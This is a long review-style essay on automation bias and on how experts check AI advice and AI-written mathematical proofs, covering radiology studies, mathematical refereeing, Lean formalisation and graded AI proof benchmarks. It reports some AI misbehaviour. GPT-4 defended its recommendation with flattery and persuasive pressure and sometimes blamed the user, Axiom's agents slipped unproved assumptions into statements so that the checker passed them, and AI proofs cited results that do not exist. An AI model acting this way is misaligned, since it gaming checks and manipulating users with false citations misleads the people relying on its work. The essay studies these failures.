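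There are two ways in which experience could have helped. The veterans may have been better at reading mammograms, or they may have been more willing to go against the AI. A simple model shows how both could be at work. Say that a radiologist adopts the AI's category on a share f of the mammograms and judges the rest independently, with accuracy a. Then:

P(correct | suggestion right) = f + (1 − f) × a

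P(correct | suggestion wrong) = (1 − f) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f, and substituting f into either line gives a. For the inexperienced radiologists, f is 60% and a is 49%, compared with 37% and 72% for the very experienced. On this reading, experience made radiologists more likely to judge for themselves and more accurate when they did.

These numbers depend on a model that assumes the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that radiologists followed the AI just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Radiologists probably followed it more often when they were unsure. The experiment had no unaided readings, so nobody can check how accurate they were on their own.

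The results also provide little evidence about the effect of fluent prose, because a BI-RADS category is only a number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Seeing the error and overruling the AI

A smaller study can separate radiologists' skill from their independence from AI more clearly, because the same radiologists read the same scans with and without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, the AI software had marked at least one normal structure as an aneurysm.

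Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 63% of these normal structures "certainly not" an aneurysm, the moderately experienced 60% and the very experienced 63%. When the readers could see the AI's marks, the figure fell to 23% for the inexperienced and 47% for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 63% for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from 9.

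So the inexperienced readers could judge these structures about as well as the veterans, but they lacked the confidence to stick to their judgement when the software's answer differed. Here, experience seems to have protected people mainly by making them more willing to disagree with the software.

But that isn't all experience does. Across all the scans, inexperienced readers working alone detected aneurysms in 69% of affected patients and raised false alarms for 19% of the healthy ones. The very experienced readers had rates of 97% and 12%. These correspond to d′ values of roughly 1.4 and 3.1, a large difference in the ability to tell diseased vessels from healthy ones. (The calculation is rough, since there were only three readers per group and the study counted a detection only if the reader found every aneurysm in a scan and reported no false ones.)

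The inexperienced readers also had the most to gain from the AI. With its help they found every aneurysm, though their false alarm rate rose to 34%. Telling them to distrust the AI might have prevented some of those false alarms but also led them to miss aneurysms.

Experts can feel pressure to agree with AI advice they doubt. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up on an AI finding even if they didn't believe it. An expert in that position has noticed and investigated the error but still passes it.

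Among the Greek teachers, however, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says the people one would expect to be the most critical users were the most likely to defer. The paper's claims are more cautious because the confidence intervals for some subgroups overlap.

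Doctors can also fail to learn from results that contradict an AI system. DHInsights describes two experiments in which physicians treated fictitious patients. An AI system had wrongly sorted the patients by their sensitivity to a medicine. The physicians saw whether each patient healed but did not notice the error. In the second experiment, the medicine had no effect, and they did not notice that either. The results closely matched those of an earlier study with laypeople, so medical training seems to have helped little.

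### When professionals ignore good advice

Professionals can also give good AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Judged against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance.

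The radiologists did respond to the AI, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions. To work out whether they moved far enough, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. Let O be the radiologist's own odds that a condition is present, and let L be how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. If the two sources are independent, an ideal reasoner multiplies O by L, which means adding their logarithms with a weight of 1 each. The best-fitting version for the radiologists was:

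log(new odds) = 0.26 × log L + 0.88 × log O

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is eight times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. The new odds should be 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the radiologists' weights, the estimate rises only to about 34%.

The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at and partly repeated what they already knew. Because of the two errors, AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. On average, these effects cancelled out. Paying radiologists for accuracy didn't significantly change the results, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI predictions.

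This finding is compatible in principle with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed bad advice most of the time. A radiologist can rely too little on a good system over hundreds of cases and still be misled by its errors in particular cases. Differences between the tasks could also have contributed to the different results. The mammogram readers saw a finished answer they could adopt, while the chest radiologists saw a probability and had studied the system's track record and 50 example cases.

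Experienced people may be especially likely to ignore good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly, with help from versions of GPT-4 that were up to 88% accurate. People with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Those without tutoring experience tended to follow the AI, which raised their accuracy, while the experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions.

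Disagreeing well is hard when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI makes 100 judgements, 88 of them correct, and a tutor overrides 20, including 8 of the 12 errors. The tutor has caught two thirds of the errors, a larger share than the EduPanel experts did. But the other 12 overrides turned right answers into wrong ones, so the final accuracy is 84%, lower than if the tutor had accepted everything.

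Experience thus seems to make professionals both better at telling good AI advice from bad and more willing to disagree with it, though the balance varies by task. Being more willing to disagree helps someone who would otherwise abandon a sound judgement, like the newer radiologists in the aneurysm study. It does harm when the expert's own judgement is worse than the AI's, as it may have been for many of the tutors.

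### Questioning the model directly

A grader who doubts an answer can ask the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes what happened when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this. Randazzo and colleagues gave them a business case in which they used GPT-4 to help recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, then analysed the conversations, which contained 4,339 prompts.

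Many consultants asked for clarification or pointed out inconsistencies. GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics and other information supporting its first recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some replies apologised for a mistake but presented it as minor, and others suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the data.

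Downes, a commentator on educational technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, the recommendation the model defended was not necessarily wrong, and a human analyst might have defended it too. The consultants' experience is therefore better evidence of how a model can respond to a challenge than of how often its responses lead experts to drop a correct objection.

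It still suggests that a model's defence of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, since the same system can argue for either a sound or a faulty conclusion. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the output. A separate system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, and outside research can backfire, as it did in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

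## How mathematicians check proofs and why they accept gaps

Mathematics should give graders the best chance of checking an AI answer without relying on the model's defence of it, because a proof should contain nearly everything a trained reader needs to verify it. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis, by contrast, may need another scan. But checking a proof is slow and difficult, and mathematicians usually check only parts of it closely. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 people who worked for publishers. One interviewee said that refereeing a paper (checking it for a journal) is almost as hard as writing one, if done well.

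Studies of mathematicians are only indirect evidence about AI grading, but they are useful because mathematicians know they leave steps unchecked and can explain why.

### Reading for structure

Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) identified three strategies that mathematicians use on a colleague's proof: reading it line by line, dividing it into parts and checking how the parts fit together, and relying on other mathematicians who have already read it.

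Greiffenhagen's interviewees usually started with the structure, looking for the turning points of the argument and reading those closely. One said that for a well-known problem, they might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because they had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another sorted the steps into those they could probably do themselves and those they had no idea how to do, then spent their time on the latter. A third admitted that after finding the first part of a 34-page paper excellent, they simply believed the second.

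Within a passage, mathematicians seem to look for the reasons that connect one line to the next. Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the undergraduates, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from another. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features.

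Mathematicians also check a claim on carefully chosen examples (Weber, 2008). A single failure refutes the claim, but a claim that holds in every example they try may still fail in another.

Referees can become suspicious of a paper before they find an error, by comparing it with results they already know. A theorem may look too strong for the technique used to prove it, or a minor result may not fit with what other papers have established. One interviewee watches for a sudden drop in detail and then wants to check every word. That clue is useful only if authors write differently when they are unsure.

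Expertise therefore affects which parts of a proof a referee skips. One editor preferred younger referees because older ones tend to skip the proof of a lemma (a small result that helps prove a larger one) if they can see how to prove it themselves. They have good reason to believe the lemma, but they haven't checked the author's argument for it.

Outside refereeing, mathematicians often trust earlier readers. In a survey of 118 American mathematicians by Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. More than half of them had never refereed a paper. *Mathematicians’ Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) surveyed a more senior group, 243 people who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious mathematics institute in Germany. They agreed most strongly with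 accepting a theorem after checking its proof step by step, and least with accepting it because a journal had published it. But only a minority rejected every ground except step-by-step checking.

Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, perhaps because they had seen more of how refereeing works. The people who had never refereed, of whom there were only seven, also trusted journals more than experienced referees did. These answers are self-reports, and mathematicians may overstate how much they check.

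### Steps that a proof leaves out

A gap is a step that is missing from a proof or stated without full justification. Authors leave gaps on purpose, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to follow. In one report from Greiffenhagen's collection, a referee complained that parts of a paper were too long, which made it hard to read.

The philosopher Fallis (2003) distinguished gaps by who has worked out the missing step. Often the author has worked it out but omits it because any expert could fill it in. Sometimes the author has never worked it out, perhaps because a similar argument succeeded elsewhere. In other cases, nobody in the mathematical community has worked it out.

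A reader can't tell from the wording which of these kinds of gap they are looking at, since an author can write "it is easy to see that" in every case. Refereeing removes some of the gaps that nobody has worked through, because a referee who gets stuck usually asks the author for details, but a referee who finds the step plausible has no reason to ask.

A short invented proof shows how much can depend on such a step. It claims that √6 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it:

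> Suppose √6 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 6b², so 6 divides a², and hence 6 divides a. Write a = 6c. Then 36c² = 6b², so b² = 6c², and 6 divides b for the same reason. So a and b have a common factor, which is a contradiction.

The gap is the move from "6 divides a²" to "6 divides a". It is harmless because 6 is 2 × 3, and a prime that divides a square also divides the number being squared. So 2 and 3 both divide a, and therefore 6 does too.

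If we replace 6 with 12 throughout, and 36 with 144, the proof reads just as well, but the step is false, because 12 divides 6² = 36 and doesn't divide 6. The conclusion is still true, and an expert can repair the proof by using the factor 3 instead of 12. With 4 in place of 6, and 16 in place of 36, the same sentences "prove" that √4 is irrational. That proof can't be repaired, because √4 is 2.

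| Number n | If n divides a², must n divide a? | Is √n irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | No (try a = 6) | Yes |
| 4 | No (try a = 2) | No |

A reader who compares the conclusion with what they already know will reject the version with 4 at once but notice nothing wrong with the version with 12. Trying a few values of a exposes both. Judging a proof by whether its results seem reasonable therefore protects mathematics better against false theorems than against faulty proofs of true ones. That may be enough for a mathematician who wants to use the theorem, but not for a grader who has to decide whether the proof is correct.

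### Disagreement about what counts as a proof

Mathematicians can also see the same gap and disagree about whether it matters. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

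The difference in confidence makes sense, since someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a flaw, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one that matters. The difference doesn't show which group was better calibrated, because there was no agreed right answer.

Inglis and colleagues also showed participants an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most of those who had accepted the argument stuck to their judgement. They may have been stubborn, or may have already noticed the gap and considered it harmless. If they had noticed it, they differed from those who rejected the argument in their criterion for flagging a problem, not in their ability to see one.

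Such disagreement seems less common for ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about two, one relying on a picture and the other on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid.

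This suggests that mathematicians rarely reject sound conventional proofs. It doesn't show how often they would catch an error in one, because a reader who checked nothing would also have accepted a sound proof of a familiar kind.

### The same proof from a colleague and a student

A reader's tolerance for gaps also depends on who they think wrote the proof. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about short proofs of three elementary statements. Each proof had a complete version and an incomplete one, which omitted details such as the definition of a new variable.

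The mathematicians first saw the incomplete proofs and heard that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They generally thought the proofs were good. The researchers then showed them the same proofs, said that a student had written them, and asked for a mark out of ten. Most became more critical. One mathematician admitted to assuming, while reading the colleague's version, that it would be correct.

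Some of this change was reasonable. A lecturer may leave a gap for students to think about, whereas a student has to show that they understand the step. One participant would accept the shorter proof of one statement from a student in a real analysis course but not from a student just learning to write proofs.

The experiment can't measure the effect of authorship precisely. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so they may have become more critical because they were rereading the proof. They were also answering a different question the second time, since a proof can be correct and still lose marks. The proofs had omissions but no false steps, so the results show that authorship affects how readily mathematicians object to a gap, but they don't show whether it affects their ability to detect an error.

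### What a referee's approval means

The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed expected referees to be reasonably convinced that a paper was correct, but not necessarily to have checked every line. In an earlier survey by Geist and colleagues (2010), only about half of the 13 editors expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Most papers have a single referee, because editors think it wasteful for two people to do so much work. Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, though some had spent 50 hours or even six weeks.

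Some referees certify in their reports that everything is correct, while others admit that they didn't check everything but are comfortable with the overall argument. An editor who has already kept the author waiting a long time may publish the paper based on a thin report.

Referees rarely report a mistake that destroys a result. They report gaps much more often, and they may not know how serious a gap is. For example, Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, regularly emailed Wiles about steps he couldn't follow. Wiles could usually answer easily, but one question exposed a fundamental flaw, which Wiles later repaired. Katz had missed the flaw earlier, when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof.

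Mathematicians sometimes suspect that a paper is wrong but can't find the mistake. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, and they still hadn't found an error. Another editor couldn't get anyone to comment on a paper and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but couldn't refute it. A planted-error experiment would count such a referee as having missed the error, even though they suspected that something was wrong.

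Most of the editors believed that serious mistakes in published papers are rare. They had some reason to think so, since mathematicians remember and retell stories of mistakes in top journals. But people, often the authors themselves, usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it in another way. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses can remain hidden indefinitely, so the interviews can't show what share of mistakes referees catch. The editors made only modest claims for peer review, and one said that it "adds a bit of certainty".

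### The defence of fixable proofs

If referees don't check everything, some accepted proofs must contain errors. Philosophers of mathematics have argued that these errors are tolerable as long as experts can repair them. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) call a proof fixable if other experts could correct its mistakes without devising significant new mathematics.

An acceptable proof must not only be fixable but also have a workable plan, with a main idea that is right even if some details are wrong. A calculus student might half-remember a textbook proof and write down a few confused lines. Any teacher could repair the attempt, but nobody would say that the student had proved the theorem.

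Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, meets this stronger standard. Kleiner and Lott (2008) found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, all correctable with his own methods. Mathematicians still credit Perelman with the proof.

There are two practical arguments for tolerating such errors. The first is that stricter checking would place a heavy burden on journals and referees. At several leading journals in 2020, the median time from submission to acceptance was already more than a year and a half, and a journal that expected twice as much work from its referees might not find enough of them. The second is that mathematicians reread and rewrite the proofs of important results, which exposes errors in them, while errors in unimportant papers do little harm because few people rely on those papers.

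A small case from September 2026 shows the kind of error this defence is about. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on the social network Mathstodon, had heard from a reader who found a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper. The main theorem of that section didn't need the lemma, but on rereading, the author noticed that the paper also described a key definition incorrectly and that later results relied on it. The referee and the reader had apparently both missed this. The author believed the problem was fixable but expected the work to be fiddly.

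### A test on 15,000 pages

The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so no single referee checked it all.

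In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems the rewriting exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but that the team also had to resolve 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record.

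机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes two of them. One was in a 1,221-page work by Aschbacher and Smith that filled a major hole in the classification in 2004. A lemma stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one of them was 1 instead of the required 2. The team fixed the lemma by replacing the equation with an inequality, but a later argument relied on the equation, so they also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

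The largest problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. One step takes a simple group from a certain family and a symmetry of it that undoes itself when applied twice, then looks at the elements the symmetry leaves unchanged. Walter assumed that the simple group arising from these elements would belong to the same family, but the agents found that starting from PSL₂(49) can lead to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family.

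*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true even though Walter's proof of it was flawed. The invented proof about √12 also has a true conclusion and a flawed argument. A mathematician who judged Walter's paper by its conclusion would have had no reason to object.

To repair the proof, Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and an idea that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then proved a new theorem to complete it. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used older methods and didn't need the new theorem.

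The classification thus passes the test of fixability, but the case also shows a weakness in the defence, because calling a proof fixable before anyone has fixed it is a prediction. The repair at first seemed to require a new result, and existing mathematics later turned out to be enough. A referee who had noticed the flaw in 1986 couldn't have known this without finding the repair.

The case also counts against the argument that mathematicians will find the errors in important proofs. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is a key part of one of the best-known results in mathematics, yet the flaw in its proof remained for about 40 years. This is less surprising if most people who relied on the theorem used only its statement and so had no need to reread the proof.

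The 34 deviations don't give an error rate for published mathematics. They are spread over a very large literature. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 715 papers and books among its sources. Nobody knows how many other errors referees removed before publication. The classification is also unusual, because for decades its importance and known gaps had given specialists reason to re-examine it.

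A separate project on the same literature found more ordinary errors. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports that a standard textbook misplaced a factor in a theorem listing the subgroups of certain groups. As printed, the condition excludes some subgroups that exist. A specialist who knows the theorem would probably read past the mistake, much as people read past "Moses" in the question about the ark.

Formal checking removes gaps from a proof, but people still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Early in Axiom's project, some agents completed their tasks by adding an unproved assumption to the statement they were supposed to prove. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid given the assumption, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these assumptions. The finished proof relies only on standard axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked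 in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before treating it as evidence for a theorem.

### Trust in the author

All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for a paper's correctness, because the author knows the argument far better than anyone else. They disapproved of junior mathematicians who waited for a journal to accept a result before relying on it themselves. None suggested that authors used gaps to hide steps they were unsure of.

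Referees give more trust to authors with a long record of sound papers and check their proofs less closely. They check more closely when the author is new, has a reputation for carelessness or is working in an unfamiliar area. A serious error can damage an author's reputation, so authors have a reason to check the difficult steps before they submit.

When a careful specialist writes that a step is easy, a referee can therefore take it as evidence that the specialist has worked it out. One of the mathematicians in the experiment by Davies and colleagues trusted students in the same way. She didn't mind a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write that proof without understanding it.

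The inference can fail even with human authors, as it did with Walter's proof, but it is reasonable when the author has probably checked the hard steps. A reader can't assume the same of a language model, which can write that a step is easy without having worked it out.

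## How expert referees have fared with AI-written proofs

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and invited anyone to try them with AI. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less and kept the answers encrypted for just over a week. The project, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), had no formal grading scheme. A question can have more than one correct proof, so an expert had to read each attempt.

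Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Most outside submissions seemed to be convincing nonsense, and experts soon questioned several that had looked credible at first.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) named only five. The company had thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it that the proof was wrong. OpenAI had received expert feedback on its attempts, but did not report whether any of the experts had endorsed this proof. The episode shows that a wrong research proof can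 look right to well-informed readers, but not how often this happens.

An expert can also miss an uncited source in a correct proof. Both AI systems that the organisers tested solved problem 10, which Tamara Kolda set. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda says both solutions used a published technique without citing it. Kolda noticed only because the two solutions were so similar.

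### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The organisers graded the second batch much more carefully. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic AI systems built on public models. One system crashed on one problem, which left 39 solutions. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

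The organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, and assigned two or three of them to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They saw animal names instead of the names of the AI systems. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements. The editors combined these into one of four verdicts for each solution.

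| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. This is close to the philosophers' idea of a fixable proof, but stricter, because the referee has to be confident in a repair nobody has made yet.

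According to the editors' summaries, no referee passed a solution that another rejected, so there were no outright disagreements about a mathematical error among the 39 solutions. The closest case was solution 2B (system B's answer to problem 2), where a step that one referee found unclear turned out to follow from a textbook formula. The referees of 8A agreed that it had a major gap but debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The referees of 1A differed only over whether its wording needed work.

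This is impressive agreement, but some of the verdicts were easy. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions were presented as incomplete, and two others were attempted proofs of false statements. The referees also had help that most graders lack. In several reports, the referee compares a solution with the human proof, so at least some referees had seen a correct answer. One referee of problem 2 was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had set it, since the referee complains that a solution failed to cite "mine".

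Referees who agree may also have all missed the same error. Nobody planted errors in these solutions, so the exercise can't show what share of errors the referees caught, and the 17 solutions that passed could still contain mistakes. Some solutions were hard to check even for specialists. One referee of 6B rated it essentially flawless but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was difficult to check line by line.

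### Careful on easy steps, vague on hard ones

Referees repeatedly complained that solutions worked through routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one. Some solutions attributed the key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited a paper that didn't contain it.

| Solution | Support for the hardest step | What the referees found |
|---|---|---|
| 4C | A theorem quoted from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem | The paper contains no such theorem |
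| 8A | A "fact" with two citations | One source proves a special case and the other is irrelevant |
| 8C | "Standard arguments" and citations to important works | The arguments don't suffice and the works don't bear on the claim |
| 10D | A definition with a citation | The definition is wrong, and the cited paper is older than the concept |

The theorem quoted in 4C was essentially the statement the system had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed this. In 3C, the proof depended on two lemmas, and the cited sources contained neither. Referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of a conjecture that nobody has proved. Someone who knew the field would therefore doubt the lemma before opening the cited papers.

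One of the mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed watches for a sudden drop in detail, and that habit would have worked well on 8C. False citations are harder to catch, because a cited theorem looks like a finished step. In 8A, the referees had to know that the cited "fact" was not in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true, and spent a long time working out how one might prove it.

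In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate collection of research-level problems. Models typically made a single false claim or unjustified simplification that made the problem much easier, and presented it confidently, for example as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, which a grader comparing their answers could mistake for independent confirmation. Similarity between answers helped Kolda spot a missing citation, but it can also mislead graders.

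### "Almost everywhere" in solution 5C

The error in 5C was subtler. In Problem 5, a curve changes over time as heat flow smooths it, random noise shakes it, and an extra push acts wherever its height is zero. An invariant distribution is a probability distribution over curves such that, if the starting curve is drawn from it, the curve at any later time has the same distribution. The problem is to determine whether there is at most one such distribution, and the answer is yes.

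Solution 5C correctly proved that an invariant distribution exists. To rule out a second, it relied on a property called absolute continuity. Call the known invariant distribution μ, and let R(x, A) be the probability that the process, started from state x, is in the set of states A at a randomly chosen later time. Absolute continuity holds at x if, for every set A:

μ(A) = 0 implies R(x, A) = 0

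In other words, a process that starts at x has no chance of being in a set that has probability zero under μ.

Suppose this holds for every x, and let ν be another invariant distribution. Because the process leaves ν unchanged, ν(A) is the average of R(x, A) over starting states drawn from ν. If μ(A) = 0, every value in that average is 0, so ν(A) = 0 as well. This rules out a second distribution concentrated on states that have probability zero under μ. (A full proof also has to show that μ isn't a mixture of two invariant distributions.)

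But the result 5C cited gives absolute continuity only *almost* everywhere, meaning for every x outside some set N with μ(N) = 0. A second distribution could lie entirely inside N, where the result doesn't constrain R.

A lamp with no switch shows why this matters. The lamp stays on if it is on and stays off if it is off. Let μ be "off with probability 1". A lamp that is off at the start is never on, so absolute continuity holds at "off". It fails at "on", but "on" has probability zero under μ, so absolute continuity still holds almost everywhere. Yet "on with probability 1" is a second invariant distribution.

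All three referees recommended rejection, and one identified the misquoted result. The editors thought that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. A missing "almost" is the kind of small change that people overlook, like "oil" for "gold" in the question about the forty-niners. But specialists had a reason to look closely here, because the problem is difficult due to the push at zero, which is too irregular for the usual methods, and 5C handled it with a citation. The solution had also called this property the "key point".

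On this problem, the referees could tell a sound new argument from an unsound one, and didn't simply distrust anything unfamiliar. All three rated Solution 5A essentially flawless, although it proved absolute continuity, rather than citing it, by a different route from the human proof.

### How often graders agree

Agreement was lower in IMProofBench. The person who wrote each problem scored the AI answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To test the scoring, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of scores. Scores were identical in 56% of pairs and within one point of each other in 90%.

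The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking scores at random on a four-point scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. One point can also separate a complete proof from an incomplete one, the distinction that matters most to someone deciding whether to accept a proof.

Graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the answer contained faulty logic. Some of the disagreement over logic is a matter of judgement, since mathematicians can differ over whether a gap counts as an error.

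Some disagreements arose because secondary graders marked a solution wrong without knowing that a result it cited existed and applied. These false alarms are the opposite of the mistake a grader would make by believing the citation in 4C. More suspicion would prevent that mistake but cause more false alarms, so graders have to know the literature or look up the source. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such false alarms from the main graders, because they wrote the problems and know the area better.

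In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used easier problems and many more proofs. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The problems came from competitions, mostly at high-school level, and the judges had official solutions when these were available.

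Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each judge's error rate, p, from this figure. If the judges make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%. But most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error, so the judges were probably less reliable on wrong proofs than on correct ones. About 57% of the proofs were wrong. If every disagreement came from one judge missing an error, then 0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096, where m is the share of wrong proofs in which a judge missed the error. This makes m about 9%.

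Both estimates depend on the assumption that judges miss different errors. If both judges miss the same well-hidden error, they agree, and the formula counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy. If 5% of the proofs contained such an error, the same 90.4% agreement would mean that each judge was wrong about 10% of the time.

Even 10% is far lower than the share of major errors that the medical reviewers missed in a manuscript, which was about two thirds, but the tasks differ. A judge needs to find only one serious error to mark a proof wrong, while the medical reviewers got credit for each error they reported. The judges could also abstain when a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. For most of the project, they saw an AI-written summary of possible problems, and they said it helped them find errors.

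Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, so the proofs themselves gave the judges little warning. Other AI models were useful checkers. GPT-5's verdict matched the human verdict on 89% of a test set, about as often as two judges agreed with each other.

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) recruited 48 experts to score AI proofs of university-level problems. Two experts were assigned to each problem where possible, and another settled disputes. This is a sensible way to resolve disagreements, but the third expert isn't called in when the first two miss the same error.

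### Errors that earlier checks missed

Later checks have found errors in work that had already passed a first review. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

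Liu also describes a closer check of eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. An AI tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions held after revision, as the Unbalanced Group Theorem did when Axiom repaired its proof.

Liu belongs to the group behind OSVerify and presents these cases to show what the tool can do. Liu doesn't say how the group chose the eleven preprints, or how many of the tool's other objections the experts rejected. The cases are good evidence that internal review can miss real errors, but not that every OpenAI preprint contains one.

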